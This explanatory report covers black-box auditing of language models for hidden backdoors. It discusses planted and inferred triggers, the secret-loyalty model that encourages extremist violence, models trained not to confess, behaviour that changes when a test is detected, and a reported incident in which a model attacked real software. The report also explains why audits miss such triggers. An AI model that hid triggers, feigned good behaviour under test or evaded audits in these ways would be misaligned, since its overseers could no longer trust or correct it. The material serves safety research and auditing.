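If there had been only one kind to find and a single occurrence had been enough, the same sample would have been large enough to find it at a rate of one reply in about 233,000. Requiring ten occurrences, with the stricter allowance for error, meant that the search needed nearly seven times as many prompts. By that standard, finding the month trigger would take about 480,000 prompts.

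Even OpenAI can't reliably find very rare failures. Its summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), puts the method's limit at about one message in 200,000. It adds that a million samples would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. The formula gives about a 10% chance of seeing such a failure at least once.

Old conversations are also a poor place to look for some triggers. OpenAI acknowledges that past traffic may not match how people use a model after a world event or a major product change. Date triggers are an extreme case. If the prompt states the current date, a trigger such as "March 2028" appears in almost no conversations from 2026 but in every conversation during March 2028. An estimate from 2026 traffic would therefore put the risk near zero, although it would be very high during that month.

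Outside auditors can run a weaker version of the same test with public data. Williams and colleagues also used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Estimates based on WildChat of how often known misbehaviour occurs were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent private data. But an auditor who relies on WildChat will miss topics that people weren't discussing in those two years.

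### When the tester can list the candidates

Semantic triggers are easier to hit than specific strings because any wording with the right meaning works. If the tester knows the category, the list of candidates is often short, such as 100 calendar years, a few hundred professions or about 200 countries. If the tester doesn't know the category, there is no complete list. The trigger could be a language, a mood, a file format, a previous refusal in the same conversation or a mention of a lawsuit. The tester can also divide any category more finely, such as years into months or countries into cities, without knowing how fine the division needs to be.

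Testing several categories at once takes fewer prompts than testing them separately. Suppose each prompt contains a year, a profession and a city, each drawn at random from a list of 100. The same 330 prompts then test all three lists. After a hit, the tester changes one detail at a time to see which matters. The number of prompts depends on the longest list, not on the lists' total length, as long as the trigger is a single cue and the other details do not interfere with it.

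This makes a broad search for single semantic cues more practical than the number of possible triggers suggests. It helps little if the trigger belongs to a category the tester did not think to include or requires several cues together.

### What changes when the trigger was never in the training data

For the same p and a, the formula gives the same number of prompts for memorised and inferred triggers, because a black-box auditor cannot look up a memorised trigger in the training data.

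How the model acquired the trigger can still affect p and a. Inferred cues may activate the payload less often. In the fish-recipe experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, sea-themed questions that resembled the training data drew misaligned answers only 1.4% to 8.7% of the time. A cue that appears in one prompt in 100 would take about 300 prompts to find if it always activated the payload, about 3,400 at an activation rate of 8.7%, and about 21,000 at 1.4%.

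Other effects may make an inferred trigger easier to find. A model has to reach it by generalising, so it is more likely to be a meaningful cue than an arbitrary string of tokens. If this inference is right, the tester can ignore most of the 1.25 × 10¹⁴ strings. An inferred trigger may also be broad. If the diplomat model from the invented example turned hostile in any year from 1939 to 1945, seven of the 100 years would trigger it, and the search would take about 48 prompts instead of 330.

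Some experimental evidence supports this kind of breadth. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored models for the benchmark described in *ToxScreen*. In some of them, the trigger was a set of phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", which made the model comply with harmful requests. They tested the backdoor with the name "Joe Biden", which appeared in none of the training examples. In one Llama model with 8 billion parameters, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked up to 97% of the time. They conclude that the model had generalised to prominent American politicians.

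That result may overstate the breadth of the trigger. In one of their tests of a Llama model of the same size with a refusal backdoor, half of the random tokens succeeded at least 53% of the time, so part of the effect may have been a general weakness in refusing harmful requests. The name "Joe Biden" was also very close to the training phrases. The experiment supports the idea that a semantic trigger spreads to related cues, but it did not include a cue that takes several steps of reasoning to reach.

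### Does the tester need to know the payload?

In a July 2026 post about the *ToxScreen* models, Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants the model to do. Their first reason is that every model already has an almost unlimited number of harmless behaviours that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when "Respond Spanish:" is put before a text. A search for any behaviour that depends on a cue would therefore produce endless false positives. Their second reason is that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears, so a tester has nothing to look for.

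The Spanish example shows that a tester needs some way to tell harmful behaviour from harmless behaviour, but does not need to know the payload. A judge told to flag dangerous advice, deception and insecure code would ignore a switch to Spanish, but could still notice a payload the tester had not predicted. The tester could also send the same prompts to the original model, if it is available. "Respond Spanish:" works on both models, so the comparison would rule it out. Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender has no trusted original.

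The second reason applies equally when the tester knows the payload. A tester who knows that a backdoored model writes insecure code still has to prompt it with the year that triggers this behavior. If a prompt does include that year, a visibly harmful reply reveals the backdoor whether or not the tester expected it.

A tester who knows the payload needs far fewer prompts. If the tester expects insecure code, for example, they can send only coding requests. If one in 20 prompts in a general audit is a coding request, the search for a year trigger takes 330 prompts with this knowledge and about 6,600 without it. The tester can also replace a general judge with an automatic security scanner that makes fewer mistakes.

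Williams and colleagues offer a practical counterexample to the strong form of the claim. Their audit of a simulated release of GPT-5.1 found a behaviour that was not on OpenAI's list at the time, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator and presented the result as if it had searched for it. They ran the test after OpenAI already knew about the behaviour, and they describe the finding as limited evidence because the behaviour was fairly common. The behaviour also appeared in ordinary traffic without a rare trigger.

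The claim is more plausible for payloads that look innocent. A general judge has no reason to flag a reply that mentions submarines, praises a politician or recommends one intelligence agency over another. Only a tester who suspects that bias would compare enough replies to detect it. Many inferred backdoors could be of this kind. When a backdoor arises by accident, there is also no attacker whose aims the tester could guess.

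A tester who knows the payload may still not identify the trigger. In one *ToxScreen* model that had learned to label harmful prompts as safe, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the planted trigger. A tester would have found the payload almost immediately without learning anything about the trigger.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2024) discuss a related way to limit false positives. They consider testing a model on a range of prompts wide enough to include anything it might encounter after release, and note that the tester would need a definition of catastrophe so strict that the model could not satisfy it by accident. Such a definition reduces false alarms but also excludes subtle payloads.

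### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

If direct search requires too many prompts, a tester might try to estimate the probability of the payload without waiting for it to appear. Ordinary sampling cannot do this because, as Wu and Hilton point out, a sample with no occurrences gives an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

One alternative is importance sampling, where the tester favours prompts more likely to produce the rare output, then reduces their weight to correct for the choice. Wu and Hilton tested it on small language models, using outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and a budget of 65,536 model calls. It beat both ordinary sampling and extrapolation from the model's internal values. Their versions need access to the model's gradients, which a black-box auditor lacks. Any version also has to find inputs that cause the behaviour,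 so it is at least as hard as finding the trigger.

Some newer methods estimate only the risk that comes from randomness in the model's replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes one that creates an unsafe version of the model, samples harmful answers to a given prompt from it and corrects the estimate for the change of model. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also concerns rare replies that arise from random variation. These methods help to measure *a* in the search formula when it is small, but they cannot increase *p*, because the tester still has to supply a prompt that contains the trigger.

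Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how a model would behave on prompts the tester had not yet sent. For each test prompt, they measured the elicitation probability q, the chance that a reply shows a particular behaviour. They found that −ln(q) for the prompt with the highest q tends to shrink by a similar factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

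Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has q = 0.0001 and the worst in 1,000 has q = 0.001. Then −ln(q) falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in prompts, it reaches 5.2 at 10,000 prompts and 3.9 at 100,000, so the forecast q for the worst prompt in 100,000 is about 0.02. Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest values in each test set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

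The method assumes that the tester knows which behaviour to measure, that the test prompts come from the same distribution as later use, and that the test set is large enough to show how the extreme values behave. Jones and colleagues did not check the method beyond a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. Most of their experiments used the probabilities the model assigned to particular words, which a text-only auditor cannot see. When they estimated q from replies alone, they needed at least 100 replies to each prompt.

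A sharp trigger breaks the assumption about extreme values. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a test of 1,000 prompts will probably include no triggered prompt, so the fitted line will describe only prompts without the trigger. In the invented example, if the trigger's activation rate is 90%, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts would be 2% when the true value was 90%. This problem affects both memorised and inferred triggers.

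The forecast might work better for a trigger with gradual effects. Prompts that partly resemble the fish recipes could have slightly higher values of q, which would show up in a modest sample. Nobody has yet tested this on an inferred trigger.

The RareTrap method uses gradual effects more directly. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used it to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive replies. RareTrap starts with 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 that lead to the most severe behaviour. It then makes variations of these, keeps only the ones that stay above the severity threshold set by those 100, and repeats the process. Each completed stage represents a tenth of the previous one, so the estimated frequency of a behaviour reached after three stages is 0.001 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) times the share of the final set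 that shows it.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reply-length threshold rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then 8,118 and finally 20,000. Eshra and colleagues used 3,700 prompts to estimate that about one prompt in 3,000 led to a reply of at least 20,000 tokens. Sampling 3,700 prompts at random would have produced only one or two such replies.

RareTrap needs a score that rises as the prompts get closer to the target. If a backdoor responds to 1940 but not to 1939, every prompt without the trigger gets the same score, so the score can't guide the search. The estimates also depend heavily on the starting prompts, which the method builds from tokens selected with the help of a second model. Changing that second model altered some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The 40-token sequences built this way are also unlikely to express a semantic cue such as a role in a particular year.

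### Backdoors that queries cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some deliberately planted backdoors cannot be found with any practical number of queries. They give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on its own data, but the company has added a mechanism that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes to the details, such as the last digits of the amount.

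The mechanism uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The backdoored model checks whether part of each input is a valid signature of the rest. If it is, the mechanism replaces the output with whatever the company chose; otherwise, the model behaves exactly like the original. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ, and seeing examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor would not help it make new ones.

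Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for any procedure for training classifiers, a malicious trainer with a secret key can plant a backdoor that a tester with realistic computing power cannot detect through queries alone. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the approach to language models and adds a cryptographic technique for scrambling the network, so that even a tester with the weights cannot detect the backdoor.

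These theorems rule out any general guarantee from black-box testing when a model's supplier might be malicious, but they do not show that inferred triggers are impossible to find. An inferred trigger has no secret key, and the model derives it from concepts that the tester also knows. An attacker who relies on inference therefore gives up cryptographic protection, since any tester who types "1940" will set off the backdoor.

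## Red-teaming and automated audits by conversation

Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults. With a language model, this mostly happens in conversation. The auditor hypothesizes what the model might do wrong, writes a scenario that gives it the opportunity, and uses the reply to decide what to send next. A skilled auditor learns much more from each prompt than someone sampling at random because one odd reply can lead to ten well-aimed follow-ups, but this requires getting an odd reply in the first place.

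The invented model trained on a diplomat's letters turns hostile when the year is 1940. An auditor who suspects that it deceives people on behalf of its government might pose as an official and ask for a letter to a neighbouring state about troop movements. The model writes a courteous, honest letter. The auditor then makes the official angrier, supplies a reason to lie and adds that nobody will check the facts. The letters stay honest, and nothing in them indicates that the date matters. After 30 conversations, the auditor has good evidence that anger and secrecy do not lead to deception, and will probably drop the correct hypothesis that the model deceives people.

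If the auditor had happened to mention 1940 in the third conversation, a few follow-ups would have been enough to identify the year as the cause. Follow-ups help narrow down a cue that has already worked once, but until then the auditor depends on luck, unless the cue has gradual effects. For example, if the model became slightly colder in letters dated 1938, an attentive auditor could notice this and try later years.

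### Petri

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), an open-source tool that automates this kind of audit. A person writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of a situation to explore or a behaviour to look for. An AI agent called the auditor turns it into a conversation with the model under test. The auditor can write the system prompt, send messages, invent tools for the model and make up their results, write the beginning of the model's reply, or roll the conversation back to an earlier point. A separate judge model then scores the transcript for traits such as deception.

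Rolling back a conversation could help the auditor find triggers, because it can compare two conversations that differ in a single detail, but it still has to choose the right detail.

Petri's first release came with 111 seed instructions. Anthropic ran them on 14 leading models and observed deception, cooperation with misuse and attempts to undermine oversight. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181. Each of two auditor models ran every seed once, which gave 362 conversations per tested model. According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes a newer version, developed with the red team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

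A few hundred conversations can easily miss a rare trigger. If a cue turns up by chance in one conversation in 1,000 and always activates the payload, an audit of 362 conversations has about a 30% chance of including the cue.

Anthropic advises seed writers to brainstorm widely, including about behaviours that may only become relevant in future models, and to draw on real incidents and other safety research. It also suggests trying drafts on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. This is a sensible way to find scenarios that provoke known kinds of misbehaviour, but a trigger that nobody has thought of will appear in a conversation only if the auditor happens to make it up as an incidental detail.

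Audits of this kind catch some dangerous models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit process on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless models. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their sabotage, so the result is weak evidence about models that behave well until a rare cue appears.

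### AuditBench

Researchers have also tested auditors with games in which teams try to identify a behaviour that someone else has planted. Sheshadri and colleagues describe one game in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective, and another in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose. Such games need skilled people, who cannot play again once they know the answer. AuditBench replaces these people with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the test as often as they like.

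To build the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They made four versions for each behaviour, 56 models in total. Half of the models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.

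To create data for training models not to confess, an automated red team extracted confessions, and another model rewrote them as replies that revealed nothing. Some models were trained only to imitate the rewritten replies. Others were also penalised for the original confessions, which made them less likely to confess.

The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

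The agent reliably found behaviours that appear in ordinary replies, such as flattery. Other behaviours appear only in certain situations. For example, one model expresses scepticism about regulating AI only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. When the model had learned this behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the agent identified it in only one of 16 runs. The training data demonstrated or described the behaviours in AuditBench, so their triggers were memorised semantic triggers.

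Another model gives only positive feedback to users who say they are researchers at Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, since it had no reason to claim an employer. It did much better with a tool that made the model write the next user message, starting from varied prompts. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated users from different companies. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs when the model was trained on documents and 14 of 16 when it was trained on demonstrations. Both results are for versions of the model with the weaker training against confessing.

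With this technique, the auditor doesn't have to guess the cue, because the model supplies it. But the technique probably depends on training that included Anthropic researchers. The diplomat model's letters were all dated between 1925 and 1938, so any messages it invented would presumably carry dates from those years, and an auditor who copied them would see only polite replies. No experiment has tested whether the technique works for an inferred cue.

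More evidence did not always help the agent. The researchers ran Petri on every AuditBench model with 106 standard seeds and gave the agent summaries of the 50 most striking transcripts. Its overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%. It found a model's deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries sent about a third as many probes of their own, and half of these agents used their probes to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Agents also mistook one model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation for sycophancy, even though the Petri summaries described it clearly.

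The most successful tools had a second model write many varied prompts, with success rates between 51.6% and 58.0%. When the agent had to write the prompts for the same techniques itself, the rates were about 35%, partly because it often ignored the tools. On the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

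### The secret-loyalty audit

Lamerton and Roger tested how much an auditor has to know in advance. They trained Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to be secretly loyal to one politician. When a user with extreme views wants to act on them in a way that would benefit this politician, the model encourages the user, even towards violence or sabotage. The trigger is therefore a memorised meaning that combines the user's extremism with the politician who benefits.

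The training data consisted of 60,237 conversations. Some showed the loyalty, while others showed the model refusing because the user was not extreme or supported someone else. Lamerton and Roger then tested the models on new conversations written by an AI model that had not written any of the training data. The loyalty activated in about 70% of triggered conversations at all three model sizes. It activated in at most one in 40 conversations without the extreme intent, and at most one in 100 with the wrong politician.

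The researchers tried five prompting techniques:

- **Direct interrogation.** The auditor asks whom the model is secretly loyal to, when, and what it does about it.
- **Assistant prefill.** The auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer, so that it seems to be about to name the person.
- **Scratchpad prefill.** The auditor does the same in what looks like the model's private notes.
- **Base-model generation.** The auditor removes the chat format and gives the model a sentence to complete, such as "The assistant has a secret loyalty to".
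- **Model-completed user turns.** The auditor sends an opening message, and the model then writes both sides of the conversation.

The researchers wrote ten prompts for each technique at each level of auditor knowledge and collected three completions per prompt, or 30 per combination. The table combines the five techniques, so each percentage for a model is based on 150 completions.

| What the auditor knows | 1.5B model | 7B model | 32B model | Best single technique on any of the three |
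|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2. Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3. The activation condition, but not the politician | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4. The politician, but not the activation condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 16.7% |
| 5. Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 33.3% |

At level 4, directly interrogating the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded five times in 30 (16.7%). In one success at that level, the 32-billion-parameter model produced incriminating text while writing both sides of a conversation. The auditor's opening message named the politician, and by the third turn the model was giving operational guidance.

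A true success rate near 10% is just compatible with zero successes in 30 attempts. At that rate, the chance of 30 failures in a row would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The 95% interval that Lamerton and Roger give for each technique runs from 0% to 11%. For the five techniques combined, the upper limit is about 2%, which is somewhat too low because three replies to the same prompt provide less information than replies to three different prompts.

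The scoring was also strict, counting a confession only if it included the right politician, condition and behaviour. The researchers required all three because models under pressure often invent secret loyalties. When they checked the 106 replies that the AI judge had flagged as successes, they confirmed only 71. An auditor who did not know the answer could not have separated real confessions from invented ones this way.

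#### Why knowing the condition did not help

At level 3, the auditor knows that the model responds to extremists but not which politician they must support. An auditor who plays an extremist supporter of the wrong politician gets a refusal, because the training data included such refusals. Using only half of a two-part trigger therefore has no visible effect.

The choice of techniques may also partly explain the result. Most of them try to make the model talk about its loyalty, and none has the auditor play an extremist supporter of one politician after another. Lamerton and Roger suggest such a sweep but think it would take too many conversations when the auditor has to search a wide range of both politicians and conditions, since each combination needs perhaps 20. With 200 politicians and 50 possible conditions, the total would be 200,000. An auditor who already knew the condition would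 need only 4,000. The knowledge may therefore have been useful even though these techniques scored zero at level 3.

#### Untrained models that look loyal

Lamerton and Roger also ran 20 Petri conversations for each model at each level. At the first three levels, the loyalty never activated, and Petri's judges gave the trained models about the same scores as untrained ones. At level 5, where the auditor knew the whole trigger, people reading the transcripts found loyal behaviour in 40% of conversations with the smallest and largest models and 50% with the middle one.

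These figures are weak evidence of detection because the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of its conversations, more than the trained version's 40%. The untrained model had no secret loyalty, so it must have gone along with some extreme requests. An auditor who saw only the trained model's result could not tell a planted loyalty from poor safety training. The five prompting techniques produced no false successes on untrained models.

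Comparing politicians can separate the two. When the researchers repeated the prompting techniques on the 7-billion-parameter model with full knowledge of the trigger, they found the loyalty in 18% of attempts with the right politician and 4% to 8% with four others. But this comparison works only if the auditor's list includes the right politician.

Petri also sometimes failed to elicit the loyalty when given full information about it. The researchers trained three more models on data in which the loyalty conversations made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the total. The loyalty activated in 55.5% to 64.5% of the researchers' own test conversations, but at level 5 it activated in none of Petri's 20 conversations with two of the models and in three of 20 with the third. Petri's scenarios apparently did not resemble the training conversations closely enough. An AI monitor that read the training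 data flagged some of the poisoned examples.

### Whether a behaviour that spreads is easier to find

The 7-billion-parameter model trained without contrasting examples of refusals showed loyalty to the wrong politician in about 13% of test conversations, after allowing for the judge's errors. This happened in nine of 17 conversations involving one politician and none of 11 involving another. The model also encouraged the user in 39% of conversations where an extremist wanted to act against the intended politician, and in 5% of conversations where the user had no extreme views.

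No training example showed loyalty to these other politicians, so they are the study's closest thing to an inferred cue. In principle, this spread should make an auditor's job much easier. Suppose an auditor plays an extremist supporter of a politician chosen at random from a list of 100. If only one name works, and it works 70% of the time, the auditor needs about 430 conversations for a 95% chance of success. If every other name also works 13% of the time, the auditor needs about 20. The politicians in the test were chosen to be similar to the intended one, so an average of 5% may be more realistic for a longer list, but the auditor would still need only about 50 conversations.

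In the experiment, however, the spread did not help. The five techniques found the loyalty in 0% of cases at the first three levels, just as with the narrower models, and in 5.3% at level 4. This was partly because the judge would have counted loyalty to a similar politician as a failure, whereas a real auditor would have been alarmed by it. But below level 5, the trained models also scored much like untrained ones on Petri's general measures, such as assisting terrorism, which do not depend on who benefits. An auditor gains from a broad trigger only by acting out scenarios of roughly the right kind.

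### Where automated searches succeed

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found many unexpected cues in widely used models by examining only the models' replies. They call the cause chunky post-training. Developers assemble the data for the later stages of training from separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour, and a model may associate the behaviour with an incidental feature of the collection. For example, when asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The form of the question had apparently triggered a habit of contradicting the user.

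Their search tool, SURF, starts with a written description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. It also has a long list of attributes that a prompt might have, such as being about cars or being in Russian. In each round, a model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes. The target model replies, and a judge scores how badly each reply fails, from 0 to 100. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each attribute a weight:

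w(a) = the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that have attribute a

If three kept prompts with scores of 90, 80 and 70 contain a true-or-false question, that attribute's weight is the sum of those scores, 240. If only one kept prompt is in Russian, with a score of 30, Russian has a weight of 30. The next round is then eight times as likely to draw the true-or-false question as Russian. A typical search repeats this for up to 20 rounds in 15 parallel runs, for a total of up to 108,000 prompts.

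Murray and colleagues examined the 75 final prompts from each search. Across six commercial models, the share of prompts that made the model wrongly contradict the user ranged from 9% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 52% (Claude Haiku 4.5). In the search for unjustified refusals, all 75 prompts worked on four of the models, including GPT-5.1, but only 1% worked on Claude Opus 4.5. These figures measure how well the search worked, not how often the failures occur in ordinary use. The failures did recur when the researchers reworded the best prompts and collected 100 replies to each version, with average failure rates in the tens of percent for most searches.

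Nobody outside the companies can check whether the cues were in the commercial models' training data. The researchers could check this for Tülu 3, an open model whose training data was published by its maker, the research institute Ai2. Tülu 3 tended to write unrequested code when a prompt used formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those occurrences came from a single coding collection. Tülu 3 also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, after training on about 250 questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. Training further versions with fewer of these questions, or with added questions about true inventions, reduced the error.

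The models mostly memorised these cues by accident and then applied them to new cases. One example comes closer to an inferred cue. Tülu 3 learned from about 220 training examples that Ai2 had made it, and it sometimes claimed that Ai2 had made other companies' models too.

SURF succeeds on these models for several reasons that do not hold for a carefully hidden backdoor. The tester describes the payload in advance, and any instance of it counts as a success, whichever cue caused it. The cues are ordinary features of prompts, so the first round already contains many of them. Partial matches also receive intermediate scores, which the search can follow towards stronger cues. In the search for wrongful contradiction, one reply scored 31 for raising unnecessary doubts about a user's request, another 73 for questioning whether people the user had named were real, and a third 91 for calling a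 question about a Chinese law a jailbreak attempt.

SURF gets almost none of this help with the narrow secret loyalty. Nearly every prompt without the right politician gets the same refusal, so no attribute gains weight until the search happens to include that person. SURF might do better with the version whose loyalty spread to similar politicians, since the model's support for one of them would raise the score. No one has run SURF on these models, so this is an inference. It suggests that SURF's success with inferred cues more generally depends on whether the model reacts to a broad range of related prompts or only to one specific situation.

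### When the cue is the absence of a test

A model could also misbehave only when it notices no signs of testing. This trigger would be present in almost every real conversation but may never occur in an audit, because the auditor's own scenarios contain signs of testing. Sending ten times as many scenarios of the same kind would not help.

For this to happen, the model has to recognise tests and act differently because of them. There is strong evidence that models recognise tests. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which leading models distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance. Oversight is also becoming harder in general. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-release tests show a weakening in several properties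 that make AI systems possible to monitor. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

It is less clear how much this recognition changes behaviour, since a model can suspect a test and still do what it would have done anyway. Using tools that read the model's internal state, Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In a November 2026 forum post about these figures, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect on behaviour was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

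#### Suspicion that a model does not mention

Auditors usually measure suspicion by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, which can mislead them. Donnelly and colleagues cite UK AISI's results for two earlier models. When testers asked after a conversation whether it had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of evaluations and Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5%. But the share of conversations in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An auditor who counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less suspicious.

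Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism to study suspicion of this kind. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 fictional documents about a family of models that write § in an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training removed most remarks about testing from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol in its answers. The trigger was a meaning the model had memorised, since the documents stated the rule and later examples paired test questions with the symbol. The payload was the symbol itself, which was harmless and served only to reveal the suspicion.

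The symbol appeared in over 99% of answers to two standard exam question sets, but in only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, a safety test of harmful requests. The model was evidently better at recognising the format of an exam than the purpose of a safety test. Telling the model in the system prompt that the conversation was an evaluation raised the HarmBench rate to 94.3%. Telling it that the conversation was not an evaluation lowered the rate to below 1% on every question set the researchers tried this on. Telling it that it was in deployment had much less effect, and 98.3% of answers to one exam set still contained the symbol.

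An auditor who did not know what the symbol meant would have seen odd punctuation and, in most cases, reasoning that did not mention a test. Tools that read the model's internal state could not reliably predict the symbol either. The model organism is easier to audit than a real model whose suspicion of a test produces no visible sign. But it is also artificial, and it does not show that training on ordinary data would lead a model to adopt a harmful rule about tests.

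#### More realistic tests

Auditors can try to remove the signs of testing. Petri 2.0 added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. Anthropic also revised the seeds, for example by adding specific names and places and making opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced awareness of testing by a median of 47.3%, so a model that had mentioned being tested in 40% of conversations would still do so in about 21%.

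Some signs that a scenario is a test are hard to remove because they are part of the test. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether a model would abuse unusual authority has to give it some. More realistic scenarios also led some models to overlook the subtler opportunities to misbehave, so those models were never really tested. Anthropic made these changes by reducing explicit remarks about testing. It expected unspoken suspicion to fall too, but had no concrete evidence of how much.

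A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation affects good and bad results differently. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during a UK AISI security test, and in its reasoning it often treated the targets as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in simulated repetitions that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. They recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model believed it was in a simulation.

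Good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety when a model suspects a test, because a model that behaves well only during tests would also pass. The more reliably a model recognises an audit, the less auditors can infer from a clean result about its behaviour elsewhere. More conversations strengthen that result only if the model cannot tell them from real use. Replaying real users' conversations, as OpenAI did in its simulated releases, should remove many of the signs of testing found in invented scenarios, but it can test only the situations those users brought up.

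## Searching for the trigger itself

An auditor who converses with the model looks for the payload and finds the trigger only by chance. Other methods try to recover the trigger directly. Some get the model to write text resembling its training examples, in the hope that it will contain the trigger. Others take a long list of candidates and measure how each one affects the model. Nearly all the tests of these methods used memorised triggers, and the few exceptions used close variants of a memorised one.

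### Feeding a model its own replies

Self-feeding is the method that needs the least access. Hasan and Hossain (2026) tested it on six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion parameters in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*. The auditor sends an ordinary message, such as a request for a joke, and then sends the model's reply back as a user message. Each step is a new conversation, so the model sees only the latest text. The chain stops after ten steps or when a keyword check finds malicious output, in which case the last message sent is a working trigger.

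Hasan and Hossain fine-tuned each of six models on 2,000 conversations. In 1,600 of them, a request such as "show my login credentials" led to the payload, a reply naming a type of attack. They then ran chains from 20 harmless starting prompts on each model. The payload appeared in 23 of the 120 chains, a recall of 19.2%, and in at least one chain for five of the six models. Sending the same prompt ten times, without feeding anything back, produced the payload for one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. The original models, before fine-tuning, produced two false alarms in another 120 chains, so 23 of the 25 alarms were correct, a precision of 92.0%.

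Low recall per prompt can still give good detection per model because one successful chain is enough. If each of 20 independent chains had a 19.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.808²⁰, or about 99%. But 19.2% is an average, and success varied widely between models. Ten of the 20 chains worked on Qwen-3, one each on Llama-3.2 and Phi-4, and none on Gemma-3. At one success in 20, the same calculation gives only a 64% chance of detection, and if a model's true rate is zero, extra chains do not help. The chains are also not fully independent, since seven of the starting prompts, including "Hello", never worked on any model.

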